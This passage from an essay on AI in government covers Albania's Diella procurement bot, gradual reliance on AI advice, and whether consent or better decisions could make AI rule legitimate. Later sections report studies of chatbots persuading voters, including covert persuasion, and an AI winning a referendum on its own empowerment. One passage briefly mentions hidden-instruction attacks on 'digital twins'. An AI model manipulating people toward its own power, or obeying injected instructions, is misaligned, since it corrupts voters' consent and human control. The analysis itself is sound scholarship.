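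The Tama election allows a rough comparison because Matsuda had only two opponents, the sitting mayor and a challenger who made no special use of AI. The mayor won easily. The other challenger got 4,457 votes and Matsuda got 4,013, so the AI doesn't seem to have gained or lost him much support. Many of his voters may simply have wanted a different mayor.

The results show that very few people care enough about AI in government to vote for it ahead of everything else. To learn whether voters would accept giving an AI system a specific power, we would need an established party to include the proposal in a broader manifesto, or a referendum on that power alone. No country appears to have held such a referendum.

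### Diella, the Albanian "minister"

Governments can also introduce AI themselves. In March 2023, Romania's prime minister presented Ion, "the world's first AI councilor", as a machine that would summarise what Romanians wanted. Kayser-Bril reports that the live conversation between the two was staged, and that Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025.

Albania's experiment has lasted longer. It began in January 2025 with a chatbot called Diella, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella helped people use the government's online services and played no part in decisions about contracts.

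On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI bot, would join the cabinet. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government work. Rama promised that the tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025) because nobody could bribe or threaten Diella. The government gave no details of how people would oversee Diella or prevent someone from manipulating it.

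Bribery can decide a tender even when software awards it. If a bribed official wrote into a road contract that bidders must own a machine that only one company has, software that applied the rules perfectly would give that company the contract. To keep tenders clean, Albania would also have to prevent bribery of the people who write the requirements, supply the data and maintain the software.

The president's decree appointing Rama did not match the announcement, because it made him directly responsible for Diella. Kayser-Bril quotes its wording, under which Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry, and concludes that Diella is not really part of the government. If a tender goes wrong, Albanians can therefore blame a human member of parliament, which they could not do if the software were legally a minister.

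The public had no say in Diella's appointment. Albanians had given Rama's Socialist Party a fourth term in May 2025, four months before he announced it, so their votes can't count as approval. Parliament hardly discussed it either. When Rama presented Diella there, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

#### The critics and the investigation

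Kayser-Bril thinks Diella could make corruption easier. Officials and companies who rig a tender risk getting caught because their dealings leave traces and an accomplice may talk. If an AI system that nobody can audit picks the winner, a few people could favour a company by changing the code or feeding the system misleading training data, and might leave no trace.

Rama has since given assurances that Diella will not work completely independently and that any interested party will be able to audit it at every step, by hand if they like, according to the Media and Information Agency's *30th Anniversary of Public Procurement in Albania Marks Reflection on Achievements*, a government account of a meeting. Such audits would help safeguard the paperwork, but a losing bidder who can read every document in the file may still be unable to tell whether somebody altered the model beforehand, unless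 the government also keeps and releases records of changes to the software.

On 16 December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced the findings of an investigation into rigged tenders at the National Agency for the Information Society, which had developed Diella. According to Tirana Times, two senior officials were placed under house arrest. By August 2026, IntelliNews reports, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director along with two owners of technology companies, and authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash. Prosecutors allege that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a businessman to make him drop his appeals against the agency's tenders. The investigation was continuing, and no court had indicted any of the accused.

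The published allegations don't show that Diella was a fraud from the start, because its own development was not among the tenders under suspicion. Some critics nonetheless treat the case as proof of fraud, and Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations do undermine the promise of corruption-free tenders, which depended on trusting the agency that built Diella. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In Albania, the answer may include whoever runs that agency as well as the prime minister.

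#### What Diella does now

Rama still promotes the project abroad. In September 2026 he presented Diella to the UN General Assembly as a way to make public services easier to use and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. On 10 November he told a forum in Paris that Albania aimed to do procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

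A week later, at home, the government described something much more modest. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* covers the launch of a centralised purchasing system in which technology will support every stage while decision-making "will remain human". Rama said Albania was ready to start building the electronic platform. Diella would gather each company's details from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect documents themselves. It would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Rama said it was "being prepared" for these tasks.

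The same day, Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in procurement. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj hopes to bring AI into the process by autumn next year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

More than a year after its appointment, Diella does not award contracts. As far as the government has disclosed, Diella has not reached drafting, the first of the five steps, in the work it was appointed to do. The November plan would take it through drafting to recommending, since people would still choose the winners. The original announcement said Diella would award every tender, which implied at least that its decisions would take effect unless someone overruled them. The prime minister can presumably still withdraw the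 title at any time.

Rama also said in his November speech that 31% of Albania's procurement procedures in 2012 involved direct negotiation with no open competition, compared with only 2.4% last year. If those figures are right, people achieved most of the improvement with new rules and better administration before any AI had awarded a contract, which weakens the case for a machine. The remaining contracts aren't necessarily clean, as the prosecutors' allegations show, because officials can rig an open competition too.

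### Two objections to rule by algorithm

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota wrote an early response to Diella in the New York Times. They argued that citizens may be too quick to welcome rule by algorithm when democratic institutions are failing. People tired of bribery might accept a system that nobody can inspect or challenge, because it looks better than what they have. Schmidt and Sorota expect these people to regret it when a decision goes against them and they cannot contest it.

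Schmidt and Sorota object to missing safeguards, which fits the experiments in which people disliked permit systems without a right of appeal. Albania could address much of their objection by publishing how the system decides and letting losing bidders challenge the results before a human tribunal.

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks that even a transparent and accurate system could be dangerous. In his reply, *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he observes that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with their superiors, delay orders they think are wrong and demand reasons, and judges block what they think is unlawful. This slows down elected governments, and Livermore thinks it should, because it also slows down a government that has become hasty or tyrannical. He thinks an algorithm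 would not provide this friction because it "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders".

Livermore worries that an AI agent will do exactly what its principal wants, while most discussions of delegation, such as Wuttke and colleagues', focus on the risk that it will disobey. A prime minister who wanted to deny road money to opposition towns would normally need the cooperation of hundreds of procurement officials, some of whom would refuse or talk to journalists. With a single AI system, he might need only the person who sets its criteria.

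Livermore therefore uses "algocracy" for algorithms that support human institutions where people can still resist, and "algoarchy" for government in which no such places for resistance remain. Most writers give "algocracy" a harsher meaning. Having a person approve each decision does not prevent algoarchy, because a thousand isolated workers clicking "approve" all day provide formal human control but don't argue with anyone.

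He accepts that Albania may be a reasonable place to use an algorithm for procurement, since it has a problem with corruption and most tenders look technical. But he points out that procurement can also be political. Local officials sometimes direct contracts to a community that is just entering political life, and the alliances they build may later challenge the governing coalition. An algorithm that removed favouritism might also prevent these alliances from forming. He also thinks a sentencing algorithm would be more consistent than judges and prosecutors, but could leave prosecutors less room to respond when a community's views on punishment change. Similarly, an automated system might handle disability benefits faster than a caseworker but fail to take account of what a claimant tells it, as a caseworker can.

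Friction has drawbacks that Livermore mostly leaves aside. An official who can delay a cruel order can also delay a legal payment until she gets a bribe, and a caseworker with discretion may use it against claimants she dislikes. His procurement example is the least convincing, because a company that loses a contract to a politically useful rival has good reason to call that corruption, whichever community the rival comes from. Albania could also preserve some resistance without that kind of discretion, for instance by letting an independent court suspend the system and by protecting officials who report interference.

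His main point holds despite these objections. Good design can address Schmidt and Sorota's concerns, but a well-designed system that replaced most officials would still remove people who could refuse an order. And as Livermore says, the better algorithms get, the harder it will be for governments to resist using them in more areas.

### When advice starts to decide

Most governments that come to rely on AI will probably do so gradually, as officials ask a chatbot for help, find its answers useful and keep asking, without ever appointing an AI minister like Diella.

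Some politicians already consult chatbots in their work. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he did not share sensitive information with the chatbots. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT".

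Swedes elected the parliament that chose Kristersson, though, and he can ignore the chatbot as he can ignore a civil servant or a friend. Asking it for the opposite view may make him harder to steer. It would be more worrying if he regularly asked it which of several policies to adopt and then followed its answer.

Councillors in Porto Alegre, Brazil, went a step further in 2023 when they unanimously passed a law about replacing stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. The law was minor and people still made the decision, but because they did not know where the draft came from, they could not check it for the kinds of mistake that chatbots make.

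Neither case is a handover of authority, but one could develop out of such habits. Suppose a housing officer decides 60 applications a week, and a new system recommends an answer for each. At first she reads every file before looking at the recommendation. After a year of finding the recommendations sensible, she reads them first. Her managers notice that she has time to spare and give her 200 applications a week, which she can handle only by approving most recommendations without reading the files. She still signs every letter, and she is still legally the one who decides. Nobody chose to give the system authority over housing, but a family that disputes a decision is now usually disputing the system's judgment rather than hers.

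The officer in this example comes to depend on the recommendations mainly because her workload has grown. She could have gone back to her old habits at any time while she had 60 files, but with 200 she can't, even if she has begun to doubt the recommendations. Human review also disappeared gradually from Australia's Robodebt scheme. Writers on gradual disempowerment fear that many small steps like these could add up to a general loss of human control.

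#### Voters and their chatbots

Voters can also come to rely on AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. Learning about a candidate is different from letting a chatbot choose one, and some of these people may only have asked what a ballot measure meant. Voters have long relied on newspapers, unions and well-informed relatives for the same help.

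Even so, a few companies supply most of the chatbots, so errors and leanings in their products could reach millions of voters at once. If one in ten of that 21% voted as a chatbot suggested, they would make up about 2% of adults. Their votes could decide a close race if the suggestions all leaned the same way, but would hardly matter if the suggestions cancelled out.

Some researchers want AI to do more than advise. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies "digital twins", AI models that stand in for individual citizens, an idea from Hidalgo's proposal. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67 taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on these choices and had them predict the volunteers' choices on pairs left out of the training. The models'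 predictions tended to be more accurate than assuming that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's.

This shows that people's views don't follow party lines exactly and that an AI can pick up some of the difference, but not that a citizen should let her twin vote. The thesis measures success by whether the model matches what people say they want, which works only while people keep forming opinions without the model. If a citizen asks her twin what she thinks about water prices and then agrees with the answer, the prediction will look accurate whatever it was. The thesis also examines attacks that hide instructions in the text these systems read, to push a group discussion towards a particular view.

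#### How to tell advice from authority

If officials accept 98% of an AI system's recommendations, they may have handed their decisions over to it, or the system may be good at easy cases that they would have decided the same way. Only cases where the officials' own judgment differs from the system's recommendation can show which explanation is right.

An agency could test how much its officials rely on an AI system by asking them to record their own decision before they see the system's. Suppose they disagree with the system on 20 of 100 applications, and researchers have planted obvious errors in five of those 20 recommendations. If the officials switch to the system's recommendation in 19 cases, and so accept at least four of the planted errors, the system is in effect making the decisions. Officials who switch in eight cases and reject all five errors are using it as an adviser.

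It would also help to look at who has to give reasons. In some offices, an official who departs from a system's recommendation must write a justification and get a manager's approval, while one who follows it doesn't have to do either. An official who follows a recommendation she believes is wrong is treating the system as an authority rather than an expert.

A software update can serve as a natural experiment. If the agency's decisions shift with the model's recommendations after an update, while the law and the applicants stay the same, the supplier has changed public policy without anyone voting on it. An outage would show whether staff can still decide cases without the system or have to wait for it to come back.

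To study voters, researchers could use obscure ballot measures, on which people have few other sources of advice. They could randomly assign some voters to consult a chatbot and others to read the official leaflet, then compare how the two groups vote. If the chatbot group were much more likely to vote as the chatbot suggested, that would show influence. Evidence of something closer to authority would be voters following the chatbot even when its advice conflicted with their own stated aims, for example by supporting a tax cut they had said they opposed.

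Nobody has published such evidence about Kristersson or his ministers, and a prime minister's private conversations would be hard to study. Albania could collect it more easily because it has not yet built its new procurement platform. It could require bid evaluators to record their own rankings before they see Diella's, and then publish how often the evaluators changed theirs.

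## Whether consent could make rule by AI legitimate

Suppose a country holds a referendum on giving an AI system the final say over its budget, and the proposal passes. Its supporters could argue that the system now has a right to set the budget, because the people agreed to it. In steps, the argument is:

1. A ruler has the right to rule people who have consented to its rule, if their consent is free, informed and general (shared by everyone it rules).
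2. A public can consent to being ruled by an AI system.
3. In this case, the public's consent would be free, informed and general.
4. So the AI system would have the right to rule.

The conclusion follows from the three claims before it, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

Consent here means the act of agreeing to a ruler, which is more than thinking well of one. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often treat public acceptance as if it determined who is entitled to decide.

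### Why consent might create authority

Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a skilled investor whose friend wastes her money. He would manage her savings better than she does, but that doesn't entitle him to take them over. She could give him that right by asking him to. Consent theories apply the same idea to the state. Laws force people to do things they disagree with, which seems to conflict with their freedom, but the conflict disappears if they chose to accept the state's power.

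Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) contains an early version of the argument that consent makes rule legitimate. Each person agrees with all the others to give up the right to govern himself and to authorise a sovereign. Hobbes calls the sovereign an actor and each subject an author of his actions, so the sovereign's decisions count as the subjects' own. Because the sovereign promises them nothing in return, they can't accuse him of breaking the agreement.

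John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the premise that nobody can come under political power "without his own consent". Few people ever declare their consent, so Locke distinguishes express consent, which makes someone a permanent member of a society, from tacit consent. A person tacitly consents to a country's laws by owning land there, taking a room for a week, or just travelling on its roads.

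Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that staying in a country can be a form of consent only for people who think they have a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages can't really leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who doesn't freely consent to the captain's rule by staying, since he would have to jump into the ocean to escape it. Hume still called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but he thought it had hardly ever existed.

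The American philosopher A. John Simmons developed this objection in the 1970s. He accepted that silence can be consent. If the chair of a company's board moves a meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed, because they know the chair is asking them, they have time to speak up, and objecting is easy and does them little harm. Hardly anyone is in that position with their own government. Simmons concluded that few people have consented to any state, even tacitly, so consent gives most states no right to rule most of their citizens.

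Supporters of the AI system could argue that if hardly anyone has consented to an existing government, a referendum would give the system more real consent than its rivals have. Hume noted that in the English revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. A referendum would at least ask every voter. But the system could do better than governments that fail the test of consent and still fail it too.

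### Whether an AI system can receive authority

Perhaps nobody can give authority to a machine, however many people vote for it. Hobbes thought that a bridge or a hospital can have a representative but can't authorise one, because "things inanimate cannot be authors". A bridge's overseer gets his authority from its owners or governors. This doesn't rule out authorising an AI ruler, which would represent people rather than be represented, but it suggests a problem with the supplier's role. When a supplier speaks for its AI system or rewrites the system's instructions, the supplier acts on its authority as the owner, which the voters never gave it.

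Whether an AI could be the ruler depends partly on what rulers have to promise. Hobbes's sovereign promises nothing, so a machine that couldn't make a promise might still fill the role. In the version of social contract theory that Hume attacks, the ruler promises justice and protection, and subjects no longer have to obey if he fails to provide them. An AI system can easily produce the words of such a promise, but it is much less clear that it can have an obligation to anyone.

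Engin and colleagues think authorisation is "structurally a human relationship", because somebody has to bear responsibility for a decision and face punishment or removal for it. Engineers can log and audit everything a system does without making it responsible in this sense. Having a second AI check the first doesn't help, since there is still no responsible person. For decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion or irreversible harm, they want a person to take part in the decision itself, however good the system is.

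The argument that AI can't be punished is a strong one about accountability, but it doesn't show that people can't consent to rule by AI. Officials can remove or overrule software even if they can't punish it, and nobody could lawfully punish Hobbes's sovereign. People also give authority to parliaments and courts, which are not persons, although their members are.

It may be simpler to treat the people behind the system as the ones who need consent. Stone and Mittelstadt do this, including both the officials who use a system and the specialists and companies that design it. Their example is COMPAS, software that gives American judges a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Judges already had authority over detention, but the software gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over it that had previously belonged to the state. A referendum that mentioned only "an AI system" could likewise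 leave out the company whose power most needed the voters' approval.

### How many people would have agreed

Suppose the proposal wins 55% of the vote on a turnout of 70%. Then 38.5% of the electorate agreed to it (0.55 × 0.70), 31.5% voted against it, and 30% didn't vote.

The share who agreed would shrink over time. If 1.5% of the electorate dies or emigrates each year and new voters replace them, about 74% of the original electorate is left after 20 years (0.985^20). If yes voters leave at the same rate as everyone else, they then make up about 28% of the electorate. Another 26% joined after the referendum and never had a vote on the system. The yes voters' share might fall a little more slowly, because younger people are more willing to accept AI in government, but some yes voters will also have changed their minds.

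Locke thought that everyone who joins a political community agrees to accept what its majority decides, even when they voted against it. He argued that a community could hardly decide anything if it needed everyone's consent, because illness and business keep people away from meetings and their interests conflict. But this argument relies on an earlier agreement to majority rule, and if Simmons is right, few people ever made one. Locke also allowed a community to require more than a simple majority. That would help less than it seems, because a two-thirds majority on the same turnout is only 47% of the electorate.

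The consent of later generations is harder to account for. Locke held that a father can't bind his children by any agreement, so each of them has to consent on coming of age. He thought nobody notices this because they do it one at a time. Hume pointed out that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, so a whole new generation can never choose its government together. He concluded that newcomers should mostly keep to the constitution they find, for the sake of stability. Engin and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that because future people can't consent to decisions made now, today's decision-makers should hold their power in trust for them.

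A government could get closer to general consent by asking smaller groups. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) want bodies such as tenant councils and tribal governments to be able to authorise or refuse algorithmic tools in their own areas. This could work for software that allocates flats on one estate, where all the tenants could meet and hear any objections. It wouldn't work for a national budget, because one town can't opt out of it.

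### Whether using the system counts as consent

People who never voted for the system would still use the pensions and hospitals it funded. Someone might argue that they consent by accepting these benefits, much as Locke thought a traveller consents to a government by using its roads.

Under Locke's own theory, tacit consent is too weak to make rule by AI legitimate. He thought it binds people only while they enjoy the benefit, and doesn't make them members of the society. He compared them to someone who stays with another family and has to follow the rules of the house. By that standard, a woman who came of age after the referendum, and whose only consent was using the system's services, would not be a member of her own society.

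She probably couldn't refuse those services either. Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways in which people lose that choice:

- Only one body provides the service. For example, a defendant can't choose another criminal court.
- Every provider uses automated decisions.
- An alternative exists but is impractical, such as a school with no admissions algorithm that is too far away to reach every day.

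Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they would be the most likely to live under systems they had not really accepted. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can justify automated decisions only when little is at stake and people could reasonably go without the service. By that standard, consent might justify automating a library's book recommendations, but not a national budget.

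Obeying the system's decisions is no better evidence of consent. Mei and Broyde give the example of Meta, one of the world's richest companies, which changed how it handles personal data to comply with European law. The company earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe, and regulators there fined it €1.2 billion in 2023, so it had good reason to comply whatever it thought of the rules. People with far less money, such as pensioners, can also comply without agreeing.

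Engin and colleagues call consent without alternatives only an appearance. They think people need both a way out as individuals and the ability to change the arrangement together. A citizen who could easily emigrate would pass Hume's test but still have no say in how the system ruled those who stayed.

A user who asks a company's chatbot for advice accepts the company's terms, but that doesn't mean she agrees to let the company decide what millions of people learn about politics. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) discusses companies that imitate public institutions by publishing rules and hearing appeals, as Meta does with its Oversight Board. These procedures may make the companies' decisions fairer, but they don't justify the companies' power to make them.

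After an AI system had set budgets for a generation, people might think it had a right to do so just because it always had. Hume thought subjects came to see long-established kings this way. People would then be accepting the system because they believed it already had the right, so their acceptance couldn't be what gave it that right.

### Whether a majority vote is enough

The best reply to these objections is to stop claiming that everyone has consented. Most people think that a law passed by an elected parliament binds those who opposed it. On this view, the law binds them because they had an equal say in the decision.

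Stone and Mittelstadt prefer this approach, which they call democratic authorisation. They argue that people who live together can't avoid limits on their freedom, so the real objection to power is that some people get to decide for others. Giving everyone equal influence answers that objection. Voters wouldn't need to settle technical questions, just as parliaments authorise insurance companies and make rules about their capital and about discrimination without setting each customer's premium. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that no democracy gives rich and poor quite the same influence, so they treat this kind of legitimacy as a matter of degree.

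This works fairly well for the 31.5% who voted no, since their votes counted as much as anyone's. It works less well for people who joined the electorate later. They have an equal say only if they can vote on the system too, so the country would have to renew its decision from time to time, or at least be able to repeal it. If the referendum settled the matter for good, its voters would have more power over the budget than everyone who came after them. (Some philosophers think a people has no right to make such a decision at all, even unanimously.)

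An AI system that nobody controlled would leave all citizens equal, since none of them would have any influence over the budget, and no person would rule over any other. Stone and Mittelstadt want a different kind of equality, in which citizens share influence over their collective decisions. In practice, though, somebody writes the system's instructions, so some people would have more influence than the rest.

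John Rawls's test of legitimacy doesn't depend on counting votes. He held that power is legitimate if rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essential parts no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that this can justify most automated systems. People may agree on basic rights, but reasonable people differ on detailed design questions, such as how much bias or risk to accept. But giving an AI the final say over the budget is itself a constitutional decision, so Rawls's test would apply to it, even if the test couldn't settle how much to spend on hospitals. The proposal would probably fail, because a reasonable person could object to losing all say over how the state spends their taxes.

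### What voters would have to know

Even a large majority means little if voters don't know what they are voting for. Stone and Mittelstadt identify two obstacles to informed consent. The first is that companies keep their systems secret, and people often don't know when a system is making decisions about them. Governments could largely solve this by requiring disclosure. The second is that some models are too complex for people to follow. Better explanations might not help everyone, because part of the public can't or won't learn enough to understand them.

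This may set the standard too high. Patients agree to operations without understanding how the anaesthetic works. They know what the surgeon intends to do, how often it goes wrong, what else they could try and who is responsible. Voters could learn similar things about an AI system that sets budgets: which decisions it would make, what goals it would pursue, who could change it and how the country could get rid of it. They would also need to know how well it performs. The treasury could have the system draft a budget each year for five years, without adopting any of them, then publish the drafts alongside the real budgets. This would show how well the system forecasts revenue, but not what would have happened if the country had followed its plans.

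Abiri suggests that, instead of explaining every decision, the operator could publish stable principles stating what the model tries to do and what it will not do, explain serious decisions in short, plain letters, and give people a reliable way to challenge those decisions. Abiri is mainly interested in whether people see AI's power as rightful, but a voter could use the same information to decide whether to consent to that power.

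Later changes to the system are a more serious problem, because voters can only judge the current version. Engin and colleagues warn that a system officials can control and inspect may stop being controllable when its operator retrains it or uses it on a larger scale. The model's name may not reveal the difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart, to argue for political positions. The newer version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Someone who had agreed to take advice from the older version would not have agreed to these changes.

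Governments change too, and people don't withdraw their consent whenever a minister resigns. But the law limits what a new minister can do, and voters can reject the whole government at the next election. The referendum could set similar limits on updates to the AI system. It might allow the supplier to fix errors, require parliament to approve any change that shifts spending by more than a certain amount, and require a new vote before anyone changes the system's goals. Voters would then be consenting to a process for changing the system as well as to its first version. Somebody would still have to test each update, because a supplier might not know that a small fix had moved money from schools to roads.

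### Consent that the system wins for itself

Consent given under threat is not free. Persuasion is harder to judge, because every campaign tries to persuade voters and elections are still considered legitimate. A referendum on giving power to an AI system would be unusual because that system, or another model from the same company, might be advising voters on the decision. This resembles a will that leaves everything to the carer who helped write it, which courts treat with suspicion even when nobody made any threats.

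Chatbots can be very persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 people in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for a particular side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

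The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, so a campaign that aimed only to win would probably leave voters less well informed. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to make up information didn't improve its results. An honest AI system might therefore be about as good at winning votes for itself as a dishonest one.

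Human campaigners may struggle to compete with AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Of the people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various groups of humans. The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. So opponents of a handover could be at a disadvantage in online discussions even if they had the better case, unless they used AI as well.

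AI can also get people to act on views they already hold. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation with an AI made people more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, but a similar effect in a referendum on AI rule with 70% turnout could gain the AI votes from supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home.

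All these experiments paid people to talk to a persuasive AI, so they overstate what would happen if the AI had to raise the subject itself. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. This moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations. Even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics, 40% of this group never saw the policy mentioned. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical ballot, the eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation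 shifted it by about 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. This is reassuring about everyday use, but less so about a referendum campaign, when many voters would ask their chatbots about the proposal. A smaller test in the same study is closer to that situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot that leaned slightly towards the handover could have a similar effect without raising the subject itself.

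To change the result, the system would still have to reach a lot of people. Suppose that just under 50% supported the handover before the campaign, and that conversations with the system won over 21 of every 100 opponents it talked to. To raise support to 55%, it would have to talk to about half of all opponents. If support started one point short of a majority, it could win a majority by talking to about a tenth of them.

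The country could reduce this influence by banning the supplier from campaigning and by testing whether popular chatbots presented both sides fairly. It could also hold a second vote after a few months without campaigning, to see how much of the support had lasted. In the 2025 experiments, around 60% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o had worn off after a month. A fall in support wouldn't prove that the system had manipulated anyone, though, because people also forget good arguments.

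## Whether better decisions would give an AI the right to rule

People who want an AI system to set the budget may think that it would govern better, and that good government is enough to justify a ruler's power, even without consent. Philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy". They usually have educated people in mind, but the argument for it would be stronger for an AI that outperformed every human expert.

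In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) admits that democracy looks foolish when judged by the quality of its decisions, since nobody would hold a vote on how to treat a dying patient. But he notes that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and that surgical skill doesn't entitle anyone to operate on a stranger. Anyone who argues that an AI should rule because it decides better therefore has to explain how good decisions could create a duty to obey.

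### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), offers the best explanation, which he calls the service conception. He thinks rulers are legitimate when they help people do what they already had reason to do. For example, a driver has reason not to hit cyclists whether or not there is a speed limit. If she is less likely to hit one by keeping to the limit than by judging her own speed, she should keep to it. Raz sets two main conditions:

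- **The normal justification thesis:** a person is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she treats the ruler's directives as binding than if she tries to follow those reasons directly.
- **The independence condition:** on the matter in question, it is better for her to comply with those reasons than to decide for herself.

Neither condition requires votes, consent or a human ruler. But as Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz also requires that people be able to find out whether a ruler meets the conditions, because otherwise they would obey the right ruler only by luck.

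Raz holds that a legitimate order replaces a person's own assessment of the reasons it covers, rather than adding one more reason for her to weigh. Suppose an AI system sets the right dose limit for 98 drugs out of 100, and a hospital pharmacist would get 90 right. If she ignores the system whenever she disagrees with it, she acts on her own judgement every time and still gets only 90 right. The system helps her only if she also follows limits that look wrong to her.

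This kind of authority varies from person to person. Raz accepted that a leading pharmacologist might have no duty to obey the government on drug safety, because she knows more about it than the government does. An AI system that earned authority this way would have it over some people on some subjects, whereas governments claim it over everyone.

### Two decisions

Suppose parliament lets an AI system set maximum doses for painkillers. Patients have reason to avoid pain and liver damage, but few can work out what dose is dangerous. If the system's limits prevent more harm than the judgement of patients and doctors would, it meets the normal justification thesis. It probably also meets the independence condition, since hardly anyone thinks it important to choose their own safe dose of paracetamol. But a dying patient might reasonably risk liver damage for a week without pain, so the system's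 authority should perhaps not extend to her.

Suppose the government has £10 billion to spare, and an AI system must choose between lower taxes and more care for the old. It may be much better than ministers at predicting how many people would stay out of hospital if they had help at home. But its forecasts settle the choice only for people who already agree on what taxpayers owe the old.

Supporters of the system could reply that some answers to this moral question are better than others, and that the AI might be more likely to find them. Estlund agrees that some answers are better. When he speaks of moral truth, he means only that if sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, which few people would deny. So the system could in principle meet the normal justification thesis here as well.

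The independence condition is a bigger obstacle. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than let an expert make a better match, and a country may likewise want to decide for itself how it treats its old people. There may be no way to compare the value of deciding for oneself with the value of deciding well. Placani quotes Raz's admission that in such cases "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined".

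The comparison with marriage is imperfect, because one voter among 40 million doesn't decide the matter for herself either. She has an equal share in a joint decision, which neither of Raz's conditions covers. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is the wrong test of whether a democracy is legitimate. Rondel (2012) similarly argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the service conception can't convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. If these arguments are right, an AI could pass Raz's test and still lack something that an elected parliament has.

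### Being right and being in charge

Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone should rule because she knows best. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If whoever is right may rule, Catholics may rule everyone else as long as Catholicism is true, and people who mistakenly doubt it have no complaint.

Raz doesn't commit this fallacy, because he gives each person a reason to obey the expert: she will act better on her own reasons if she does. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) thinks the only plausible case for rule by experts is that they make up for other people's shortcomings in this way.

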